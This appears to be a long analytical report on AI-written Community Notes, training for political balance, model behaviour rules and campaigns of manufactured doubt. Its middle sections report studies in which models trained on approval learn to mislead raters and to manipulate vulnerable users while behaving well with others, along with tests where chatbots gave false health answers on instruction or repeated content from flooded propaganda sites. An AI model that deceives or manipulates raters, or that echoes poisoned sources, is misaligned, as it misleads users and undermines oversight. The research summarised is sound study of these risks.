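In June the Community Writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those X displayed. Human ratings still decide which notes appear, but the company's models now strongly influence what people get to rate. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

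### Do raters prefer AI notes?

Li and Bakker, who had also worked on the RLCF proposal, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). Grok searched for evidence, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether to write a note and drafted it. They hadn't trained either model on ratings, so the trial shows how well an AI writer can do without RLCF.

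The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters to compare these notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. They sorted the raters by X's estimate of each rater's viewpoint.

| Raters' viewpoint | Average share rating AI notes helpful | Average share rating human notes helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 68% |
| Centre | 90% | 77% |
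| Right | 73% | 67% |

The advantage shrinks towards the extremes of the viewpoint scale. In the study's main statistical model, it disappears at about −1 on the left but at only about 0.55 on the right. The model therefore predicts that strongly right-leaning raters would prefer the human notes.

Despite the better ratings, X displayed 13.1 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18.0 percent of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. An AI writer can respond only after enough users have asked for a note, so its notes usually arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. The median AI note had 22 ratings, and the median human note had 51.

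For a fairer comparison, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have been displayed was too small to rule out chance.

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) covers all 423,915 notes in a seven-month dataset ending in March 2026, including 31,464 written by AI accounts. Purnell wrote the study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation. X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. The gap was wider on political subjects, where X displayed 15.8 percent of the AI notes and 5.7 percent of the human ones.

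These figures look much better for AI than the raw results of the three-month trial, but Purnell didn't compare AI and human notes on the same posts. AI accounts write only about posts that users have indicated need a note, and X limits how many notes an unsuccessful account can submit. Both rules should raise the AI success rate whether or not AI writes better notes.

Neither study measured accuracy. Li and Bakker found that the AI cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes, compared with 1.6 percent for people, who more often cited posts on X. A note that cites good sources is more likely to be accurate, but it can still misrepresent them.

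In Purnell's data, raters called the note argumentative or biased in 21 percent of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes and 33 percent of those on human notes. They called the note incorrect at almost the same rate, 31.9 percent for AI notes and 31.6 percent for human notes. AI notes also received slightly fewer unhelpful ratings overall. Across all ratings, raters called AI notes incorrect about 10 times in every 100 and biased about 7 times, compared with 11 and 12 times for human notes. Most of the AI's advantage on these two complaints therefore came from tone. Raters may be wrong when they call a note incorrect.

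Rejection doesn't reliably indicate error either. Purnell found that AI notes often failed because they took a joke seriously and corrected it, and in half of the unhelpful ratings on AI notes, raters said the post hadn't needed a note. Other notes failed because only one side liked them. DiResta describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Its evidence was screenshots of the Associated Press website, taken while the agency was updating its totals. The Associated Press, the governor and law-enforcement officials disputed the claim. People and AI programs both proposed corrections, but none passed. A model trained with RLCF on those ratings would learn to treat the corrections as failures.

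### Training against political slant

Two studies from 2026 examine political balance in AI training without using Community Notes. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes a method meant to stop models from treating matching left-wing and right-wing subjects differently, for example by criticising Christianity freely while hedging about Islam. An AI judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, and the highest reward goes to a 3, which means the answer falls midway between left-slanted and right-slanted texts on the topic.

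The method multiplies this reward by a score for helpfulness, so a balanced but useless answer gets no reward. RLCF as proposed lacks this sensible defence against bland answers. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts. Its score for balanced treatment rose from 21 to 62 percent, and its score for helpfulness across both sides rose from 52 to 95 percent. Both scores were better than those of every leading commercial model in the comparison.

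Those tests measure balance and helpfulness, not factual accuracy. If the two slanted texts agree that humans caused global warming and argue only about a carbon tax, the method should leave that fact unchanged. If the right-slanted text disputes the cause, an answer that partly disputes it may earn the highest reward. The researchers say the method targets only the points the two sides contest and preserves consensus positions. But a campaign that persuades one party to dispute a finding makes that finding one of the contested points.

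The researchers acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue "is not necessarily the consensus position" and that the trained model inherits any imbalance in the slanted texts. They also cite an earlier finding by Fulay and colleagues that training models to be truthful can itself make them appear more left-leaning. If so, moving a model back to the political centre might undo some of the gain in truthfulness.

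*The Neutral Mask* also examines the internal activity of its model, Llama 3.1 8B, to see how alignment training makes the answers neutral. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, the study found a direction in the trained model's activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. It then ran 84 prompts through the model as it was before and after alignment training, and measured where each prompt fell along that direction.

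After alignment training, the prompts occupied less than a quarter of their former range. Five internal features linked to recognisable partisan arguments, such as attacks on Joe Biden, were sometimes active in the earlier version but inactive on every prompt in the later one. Artificially strengthening two of these features made the earlier version write partisan text, while the later version's text stayed balanced.

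But the partisan structure was still there. Earlier experiments had reversed the trained model's stance by pushing its internal activity along the full partisan direction. The study concludes that alignment training disconnected this structure from the model's normal output without removing it. This evidence comes from one small model, and others may work differently.

The finding implies that, on factual questions, a model that answers an anonymous user neutrally may answer differently once it has guessed the user's party. For example, it could give a Democrat a straight answer about global warming and a Republican a hedged one. This would succeed if training rewarded each user's own approval.

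### Evidence can change misled people's minds

The best argument for trusting approval is that people who hold false beliefs can still respond to good evidence. A model trained on their approval might then learn to get it by explaining the evidence well, and a doubt campaign would have less influence over the training.

In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it. Each person then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. For some, the model argued against the theory and responded to their specific evidence, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject. The arguments reduced belief by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and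 judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

Follow-up studies suggest that the conversations worked because of the evidence the model presented. In *Just the Facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the model's instructions and found that the conversations lost their effect when the model had to argue without facts. *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so people were apparently not just deferring to a machine.

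These results are encouraging because they suggest that partisans can be persuaded, but the model was accurate because the researchers had asked it to argue against false theories. *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite instruction. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the model argued either for or against it. The model was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it.

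Participants also rated the model more positively when it promoted the conspiracy theory. For a training method based on approval, this is more worrying than the change in belief, because the model would have earned a higher reward for arguing the false side. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote conspiracies, and a later conversation correcting the false claims reversed the damage. Both remedies require someone to value accuracy separately from approval.

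A much larger study had similar results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Persuasive answers often contained many factual claims, and the models made more mistakes as they included more of them.

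People who rate Community Notes also see much less evidence than these participants did. A note is a few dozen words long and can't answer a reader's particular objections. A doubter who might have changed their mind after three rounds of conversation may quickly reject the note.

### Models that learn to mislead their raters

RLHF can make a model better at winning approval without improving its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge the results. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare approval with accuracy.

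After training, the models' work was no more accurate, but people were more likely to judge it correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs whose faults were harder to find. They learned this without being told to deceive anyone, because the training rewarded wrong answers that people failed to catch.

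Asking two opposed camps to approve a model's answers would catch some errors. If the model invents evidence that favors Democrats, Republicans have a reason to look for the mistake. Both camps have less reason to look for an error that favors neither side, and both may miss one that takes an hour to find.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies models that learn from the feedback of simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative answers. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Someone who looked only at the average rating, or at a few ordinary conversations, could easily miss the problem.

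Community Notes has some protection against this because everyone sees the same text, whereas a chatbot in private conversations can tell Democrats that humans caused the warming and Republicans that the question is open. A developer who wants to use RLCF for a chatbot should therefore collect ratings from both camps on the same answer, without telling the model who will read it.

### When the most approved answer is the most accurate

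Approval can be a good guide to accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes before X allowed AI writers, so the study can't show how accurate notes would be if a model trained on approval wrote them.

In this invented example, an accurate note gets more approval than a false one only if enough raters spot the false note's error. Suppose raters who see no error approve of a plain, accurate note 70 percent of the time and a polished, false one 90 percent of the time. Raters who spot an error always reject the note. If 30 percent of raters spot the false note's error, its approval falls to 63 percent, which is below the accurate note's. If only 15 percent spot it, the false note gets 76.5 percent, which is above the accurate note's. The two notes get equal approval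 when about 22 percent of raters spot the error.

Now suppose a doubt campaign has misled one camp. Nobody in that camp notices the error in the false note, and half think they see an error in the accurate one. In the other camp, 30 percent still spot the real error.

| | Unaffected camp | Misled camp | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate note | 70% | 35% | 52.5% |
| Polished false note | 63% | 90% | 76.5% |

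The false note wins easily, even though the unaffected camp still prefers the accurate one.

Rewarding approval from both sides favours accurate answers only if enough people in each camp can recognise a false answer, and few in either camp mistake a true one for false. Raters also have to mark down answers that leave out the main point, or the model will learn to be vague. And the reward model has to keep predicting ratings correctly as the writing changes. Because it is trained on past notes, it may overrate a new kind of misleading note until people have rated some.

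Some questions meet these conditions quite well. If a note links to the original of a viral flood photograph to show that it is ten years old, raters from both parties can check the claim in a minute, and few have a reason to deny what they see. The cause of global warming is much harder to check, and most Republicans already believe the accurate answer is wrong.

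## Written rules that depend on whether experts disagree

Besides using ratings, developers write rules for how a model should answer. Some of these rules call for a plain answer on settled questions and several views on disputed ones, which avoids the false balance of a midpoint target. But a person or the model still has to decide which questions are disputed, and a campaign that influences this decision can change the model's answers without persuading any raters.

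### What the rules require

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model should answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasize the positions that have "the strongest scientific support". If a topic has several perspectives, the model should give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". If no valid opposing perspective exists, it should answer without "false neutrality".

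OpenAI has since revised the document at least twice, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The December 2025 revision was mostly about teenage users. The 18 August 2026 revision clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "Why did scientists stop blaming humans for global warming?"

OpenAI would rather not train its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But the clause on factual questions still requires a judgment about which sources are reliable and which positions the science supports.

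Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should offer balance where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Claude's confidence should follow the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies take a different position.

The company also gives Claude shorter instructions at the start of each conversation in its app. A passage on politicians and parties in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (9 November 2026) has Claude state "settled facts and broad consensus plainly" and add no verdict on what is "genuinely contested". Claude may also decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue.

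Under a separate instruction, Claude should end any persuasive piece a user requests with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, even if it agrees with the position. An essay arguing that humans caused global warming might therefore end with a paragraph of objections, even though a user who asks what caused it should get a plain answer.

The US government has its own rules for the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The director of the White House budget office later told agencies how to apply it and set out two principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Models must be truthful and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". They must also be politically neutral, and developers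 may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to put these principles into their buying policies and give staff a way to report answers that break them. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, the guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The guidance exempts national security systems and doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public, though a company may find it simpler to sell everyone the same model.

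### What a campaign would have to produce

A few credentialed dissenters should have little effect under OpenAI's rule. If 97 of every 100 climate scientists accept that humans are causing global warming, a strictly proportionate 300-word answer would give the dissenters nine words. However, the rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. In Gallup's 2026 poll, about a third of American adults attributed warming to natural changes, so a model that went by public opinion would give their view about 100 words. The rule also includes evidential support, which should bring the answer closer to the scientists' view, but a party split can change the level of acceptance without any new evidence.

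The federal clause sets no such proportions. It requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty whenever reliable information conflicts, and one official report might be enough to create such a conflict. A sensible developer would limit the caveat to what is uncertain, such as how fast the planet will warm. But the developer also has a contract to protect, and a caveat is less likely to draw a complaint than a plain statement that an official disputes.

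Anthropic's wording is harder to exploit because it requires a dispute to be genuine. That is the right test for manufactured doubt, but the model has to identify which disputes are manufactured using what it learned from the public record that the campaigns tried to distort.

| Rule | A few credentialed dissenters | An official report | Many web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A brief mention | Possibly a substantial second view, if the model trusts the agency | Little effect, unless they pass for reliable sources |
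| Anthropic | Little effect, unless the dispute looks genuine | Not enough alone, because the evidence comes first | Could help a dispute look genuine |
| Vought | Possibly a caveat | Probably a caveat, if it contradicts other reliable sources | Little effect, unless they pass for reliable sources |

These are interpretations of the rules' wording, and a trained model may not behave as its developer intended. Still, published rules have an advantage over a reward model because outsiders can read them and point out weak clauses.

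An official report looks like the most effective tool for a campaign with allies in government. Most people and most rules sensibly treat a government science agency as a reliable source. The report carries that authority even if its authors hold views that few of their colleagues share.

### The Energy Department's climate report

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, recruited five well-known critics of mainstream climate science to review the subject. They were the atmospheric scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer, the climatologist Judith Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. The group, called the Climate Working Group, had about two months to write its first draft, and the Energy Department published the report in July.

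The five did not deny that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that the warming does less economic damage than commonly believed, that many climate models predict too much of it, and that the direct effect of American emission cuts on the climate would be too small to detect. They also argued that natural variability, limited data and flawed models make it hard to attribute climate change to human emissions. Someone who wanted to hedge on the cause of warming could cite that last argument and name a government department as the source.

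Wright defended the report, saying he had chosen its authors for their rigour and honesty and had no control over their conclusions. The department said its own experts had reviewed the draft, and it invited public comments. It presented the report as an attempt to open up a debate that had become too closed. Parts of the report were reasonable. For example, many mainstream researchers also think the highest-emission scenario, which earlier studies often used, is now unlikely.

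The report's use of other people's research was harder to defend. Zeke Hausfather complained that it used a figure from his work to suggest that models overestimate warming, but left out his main finding that past models had predicted warming well. The figure was genuine, and the simulated propagandist also passed on genuine contrary results to policy-makers.

In September 2025, more than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a rebuttal more than 400 pages long. The same month, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in their own review that the evidence of harm from human-caused greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute".

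A careful reader could easily weigh five authors against the National Academies, but a model that only checks whether official sources conflict would find that they do. The rebuttal doesn't remove this conflict and might make the subject look more disputed, because a search tool now finds two long, conflicting documents on climate science where it would once have found none.

Environmental groups sued over how the department had set up the working group. A federal law requires advisory committees to have balanced membership and meet in public. Wright disbanded the group in September 2025, and a district court later found that it had violated the transparency rules. Under a rule based on how a body chose its experts, the report could have been discounted before any court ruled, because the department had named all five authors.

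### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. The agency proposed to repeal the finding in July 2025, when the Energy Department released its report, and completed the repeal in February 2026.

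*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes a court motion that about 20 states and many cities and environmental groups filed on 29 July. According to the motion, the EPA first relied on the working group's draft report to argue that regulating vehicle emissions would be "futile". In the final repeal rule, the agency said it was no longer relying on the report. It instead used a new analysis, which the challengers say rests on methods and data the agency had not previously disclosed.

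Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, calls the group "five of the top people in the field" and considers the motion trivial. The challengers want to win a lawsuit. But both sides agree that the agency changed its analysis between the proposal and the final rule. The EPA ultimately relied mainly on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorise it to regulate vehicle emissions because of global climate change. So the report helped start the repeal, but the agency evidently didn't want to defend it in court.

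The lawsuits have moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) dates the first challenge to 18 February. On 22 April the appeals court in Washington set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments. In June, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that environmental and public-health groups argued the agency had not followed adequate procedures.

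By mid-August the court still had no schedule for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a site sceptical of mainstream climate science. The July motion asked for a 30-day pause so that the EPA could redo part of its analysis. Menton suspects the court will let the case run until 2029, when a new administration could take office.

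In the meantime, the agency weakened emission standards for vehicles after revoking the finding, and by September it was doing the same for power plants, according to Earthjustice's *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026). Earthjustice represents groups challenging the repeal.

The court could uphold the repeal because of what the Clean Air Act allows, or strike it down because the agency didn't give the public enough notice. Neither ruling would be evidence about what is warming the planet. But a model asked whether greenhouse gases are dangerous might cite the repeal as a sign that official opinion has changed, which would be true in a narrow sense. An answer that depends on a government agency's position can change after an election.

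### A changed page on vaccines and autism

In a simpler example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public-health agency, changed its website on 19 November 2025. The agency had told readers that vaccines do not cause autism. It now called this "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old statement as a heading, with an asterisk and a note explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate health committee.

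Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself. His department described the new text as evidence-based science. The best argument for the change is that most of the research concerned the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine or a mercury-based preservative, and researchers have studied some other infant vaccines less thoroughly.

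But no study can rule out every possible effect, so by the same standard no one could ever say that a medicine doesn't cause a particular side effect. The tobacco industry used to demand this kind of certainty. A Danish study published in 2019 followed more than 650,000 children and found no increased risk of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In December 2025 the World Health Organization's vaccine-safety committee reviewed the research and reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism.

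The Energy Department's report took five authors several months, while the CDC only had to edit a web page. OpenAI's emphasis on the strongest scientific support and Anthropic's instruction to follow the evidence over official bodies would probably both preserve the plain answer. The federal clause is probably more vulnerable, because the CDC and the World Health Organization now contradict each other, and a federal agency buying a chatbot can hardly call the CDC unreliable.

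Vought's memo doesn't mention vaccines or climate. A vendor could cite the principle of truthfulness to defend a plain answer, but it would have to be willing to argue with its customer.

### How chatbots answered in tests

Users may not see a model's default answer, because other companies build products on the model and add their own instructions. In a June 2025 paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Natansh Modi and colleagues tested this by instructing five models to give false answers to health questions in a confident scientific tone, with invented references. One of the false claims was that vaccines cause autism.

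| Model | False answers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 |
| Llama 3.2-90B Vision | 20 |
| Grok Beta | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 |

This was a test of obedience, so it doesn't show what the models tell an ordinary user who asks about vaccines. The models are also old now, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. But the result shows that a sound default rule is of little use if a customer can switch it off. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI lets users and developers override the default of objectivity, although its usage policies forbid some forms of deception. In its own ChatGPT, OpenAI wants to prevent outside customisation that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

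Grok's answers on climate had improved by November 2025, but nobody outside xAI can tell from the answers whether the cause was a written rule, new training or different sources. OpenAI has a rule against softening the facts for a sceptical user, which Llama-3.1-8B did in Cheon's 2026 experiment. Under that rule, the facts in an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its position just to agree with someone.

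### Flooding the web with pages

A campaign without allies in government can still publish many web pages. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian sites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, most of them copied from Russian state media and similar sources. Few people read the sites, so some researchers suspect they are meant for AI systems. The pages could influence a model by entering its training data or by appearing in its web search results. Search works faster because it doesn't require training a new model.

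In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Copilot, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce propaganda. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33 percent of the 450 answers and debunked them in 48 percent. In 56 answers, they linked to the network's articles.

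Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed the explanation in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, and found that only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, sometimes to warn about them. The references mostly came up on narrow subjects that better sources had not covered, a gap researchers call a data void. On this account, the chatbots cited the network because they could find little else, and the number of pages it published had not changed what the models treated as true.

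The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard started from claims the network had already promoted, and two of its three kinds of question invited the chatbot to go along with them. This is a fair test of how chatbots respond when a propagandist has picked the subject, but it overstates the risk for an ordinary user. Neither test can show how much the pages affected training, because both measured only the chatbots' answers.

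The data-void explanation is only partly reassuring. It would be very hard to publish enough web pages to outweigh a century of writing about carbon dioxide, so the broad answer about the cause of warming is probably safe from this kind of attack. But a campaign can invent a new, narrow claim, such as a fault in one weather station or a side effect of one batch of vaccine, and publish thousands of pages about it before any scientist has heard of it. A model that looks for reliable sources would then find none, and could at best answer that it found no good evidence either way.

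Some chatbots used to decline to answer more often in this situation. In August 2025 NewsGuard repeated its monthly test of ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. A year earlier, they had given no answer 31 percent of the time, but now they always gave one. Over the same period, the share of answers repeating a falsehood rose from 18 to 35 percent. NewsGuard attributed the change largely to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions on almost any subject, even where most of what they could find was propaganda.

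## Defences, and the risk of suppressing real dissent

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren thought that bacteria caused them, and in 1984 Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics. The two won a Nobel Prize in 2005. A developer building an expert-consensus target in 1984 would have seen them much like the scientists quoted in the tobacco industry's 1954 booklet, as a few qualified people disputing what almost everyone else in the field accepted. A defence that screened out the booklet's scientists could easily have screened out Marshall too.

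Some defences avoid the risk of suppressing real dissent because they deal only with dishonest ratings. Random sampling of raters makes it expensive to sway ratings with fake accounts, and median-based reward learning leaves raters little to gain by lying. Neither helps when raters sincerely believe a campaign's message. In that case, a developer needs a way to tell manufactured doubt from honest dissent.

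### When agreement is good evidence

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) argues that outsiders can rely on a consensus if knowledge is the best explanation for it. They first have to rule out luck, a shared error that the experts are unlikely to correct on their own, and agreement for reasons other than evidence. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe radiation doses when they wrote a report for the US National Academy of Sciences. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

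Miller sets three conditions, each a matter of degree. The experts must share standards of evidence and basic concepts. Several kinds of evidence must appear to agree, and the experts must not be ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence. The experts must also be socially diverse, including in who pays them. To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines that many different kinds of study find second-hand smoke harmless, and that tobacco companies turn out to have supported them all.

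By 1958 the case against smoking met these conditions well. Studies of hospital patients and of mice supported the same conclusion, and the people who accepted it included a chemist at R. J. Reynolds.

The ulcer consensus did worse. In 1954 a prominent scientist named Palmer published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, and the field then paid little attention to the theory's lower-status supporters. Standard physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to object, because a chronic illness required a continuous supply of antacids, while an infection required only one course of antibiotics. Miller uses the case to show that unrelated biases can push people towards the same mistake. But this diagnosis is much easier in hindsight. In 1980 a developer would have had to notice evidence that most specialists had neglected.

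### Tests for harmful dissent

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, examined the dissenters instead of the consensus. They chose not to judge dissent by its motives, because it is very hard to establish why a scientist holds a view and some people who reject climate science are sincere. Selfish motives can also be useful, since a wish to be first can lead researchers to try different approaches. They proposed four conditions and consider dissent harmful to knowledge if it meets all four.

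| Condition | Tobacco industry's doubts about cancer | Marshall and Warren's doubts about acid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting the accepted view would do serious harm | Yes | Possibly, if patients gave up a treatment that helped |
| The dissenting research breaks accepted standards | Yes | Arguable for the self-experiment, which had one subject |
| It protects producers at the public's expense | Yes | No, it threatened antacid sales |
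| Producers and the public bear different risks | Yes | Yes |

The second condition is the easiest to check. Biddle and Leuschner describe research on low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen. Ninety percent of government-funded studies linked it to harmful effects, and no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although an expert toxicology panel had advised choosing animals that respond to the type of chemical being tested. Anyone can look up the strain of rat without guessing at the researchers' motives.

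The third condition clears Marshall, but it also clears people who deny that HIV causes AIDS and people who say childhood vaccines are unsafe, since both groups threaten drug companies' profits. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann made this objection in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). Biddle and Leuschner can answer that they never claimed to identify every harmful case, but a developer who used their test would still miss some of the best-known ones.

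De Melo-Martín and Intemann also doubt that the second condition can settle real disputes, because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone broke the rules. One side may discard as noise what the other considers the main result. A simple test of financial interests does no better. According to Katherine Furman's review of *The Fight against Doubt*, it would count against Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccines who has investments in the industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC with investments in alternative energy.

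*Who's Afraid of Dissent?* argues that targeting dissent is "both misguided and dangerous". Michael Siegel's experience, which he describes in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of secondhand smoke exposure?*, shows that the danger is real. Siegel had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, but after he criticised anti-smoking groups for exaggerating some of the evidence, other campaigners accused him of taking tobacco money and the organisers of a tobacco-policy mailing list expelled him. In ecology, *On allegations of invasive species denialism* found that accusations of science denial against critics of mainstream views on invasive species were unfounded.

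De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather build justified trust in scientists than target dissent, so that bad dissent does less damage. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki took AIDS denial seriously partly because he suspected mainstream scientists of racism, and 330,000 avoidable deaths followed, according to Furman's review. But trust takes years to build, and those deaths are also a reason to act against harmful dissent in the meantime. Erin Nash replies in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* that inaction is dangerous too, so targeting dissent is sometimes the best option.

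Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, tries to repair the four conditions. Miller considers dissent inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, if acting on it would spread the risks of error unfairly, or if its standards of evidence practically rule out one result. In an example of the last problem, an industry researcher fed ladybirds genetically modified corn, and almost all of them were dead after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. A developer could check for this kind of flaw, but would find it much harder to decide which processes are legitimate and which distributions of risk are fair. Miller leaves those questions to ethics and politics.

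These tests are therefore safer for judging how much weight a study deserves than for deciding whose views a model may mention. A better study can correct a mistaken judgement about one study of rats, but a blacklist would have excluded Siegel's views.

### Weighting raters by accuracy

A developer can mix questions with known answers into the rating work and give more weight to people who do well on them. For a question with two options, if raters make their errors independently, the best weights follow a standard formula:

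weight = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

A rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses gets zero. One 90 percent rater outweighs five 60 percent raters. This weighting works well against careless raters and cheap fake accounts.

Rewarding raters who do well on general-knowledge test questions does little against a campaign that has misled competent people. Someone can be excellent at arithmetic and geography but wrong about the climate. College-educated Republicans have been no more likely than other Republicans to accept that humans are causing climate change, so rewarding general knowledge might not bring Republican raters any closer to the evidence. An organised group could also answer the test questions honestly and misreport only on the topic it is targeting.

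The developer could test raters on climate science itself, but would then have to decide which answers are right. Barry Marshall, who correctly argued that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, would have lost marks for saying so on a test written in 1980.

Some methods estimate raters' accuracy without an answer key by checking how often each rater agrees with the others. The best known is the Dawid–Skene method (1979). According to *Best-of-∞* (2025), this method assumes that the most frequent answer is correct. If 60 of 100 raters hold the same false beliefs about climate, it will therefore rate those 60 as reliable and give the other 40 less weight.

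### The whole body of evidence, and who paid for it

Selective sharing works by leaving out findings, so a developer could reward answers for reporting all the relevant evidence. In the earlier example of 20 small studies, an answer would get full marks for giving the overall totals and lose marks for citing only the five contrary studies.

The developer still has to decide how to combine different kinds of evidence, and Miller points out that no neutral formula exists for this. Even researchers who agree to rank randomised trials above observational studies can reach different conclusions from the same papers.

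The published record may also be skewed. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* warns that if scientists discourage certain findings regardless of their validity, the literature can overwhelmingly support a claim that is more often false than true. Suppose 40 studies support a claim and 60 contradict it, but journals publish 90 percent of the supporting studies and 10 percent of the others. Readers will find 36 papers for the claim and 6 against, and even a complete summary of those papers will mislead them. Companies can produce the same imbalance by funding researchers whose methods suit them.

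A complete summary also gives new ideas little space. Most of the literature on ulcers in 1984 supported the acid theory, so an answer based on the number of papers would have barely mentioned bacteria. The reward could give extra credit for describing the best contrary evidence and how much of it there is. That would have helped Barry Marshall's bacterial theory, but it would also ensure that answers mentioned the latest research funded by a doubt campaign.

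Discounting funded sources is a more direct response to biased production. In the bisphenol A studies, a reader who knew the funder could almost always predict the result. But labelling studies by funder doesn't stop selective sharing, because the contrary result that a company passes on may come from an honest, independent scientist. Readers would have to apply the discount to whoever chose which studies to share.

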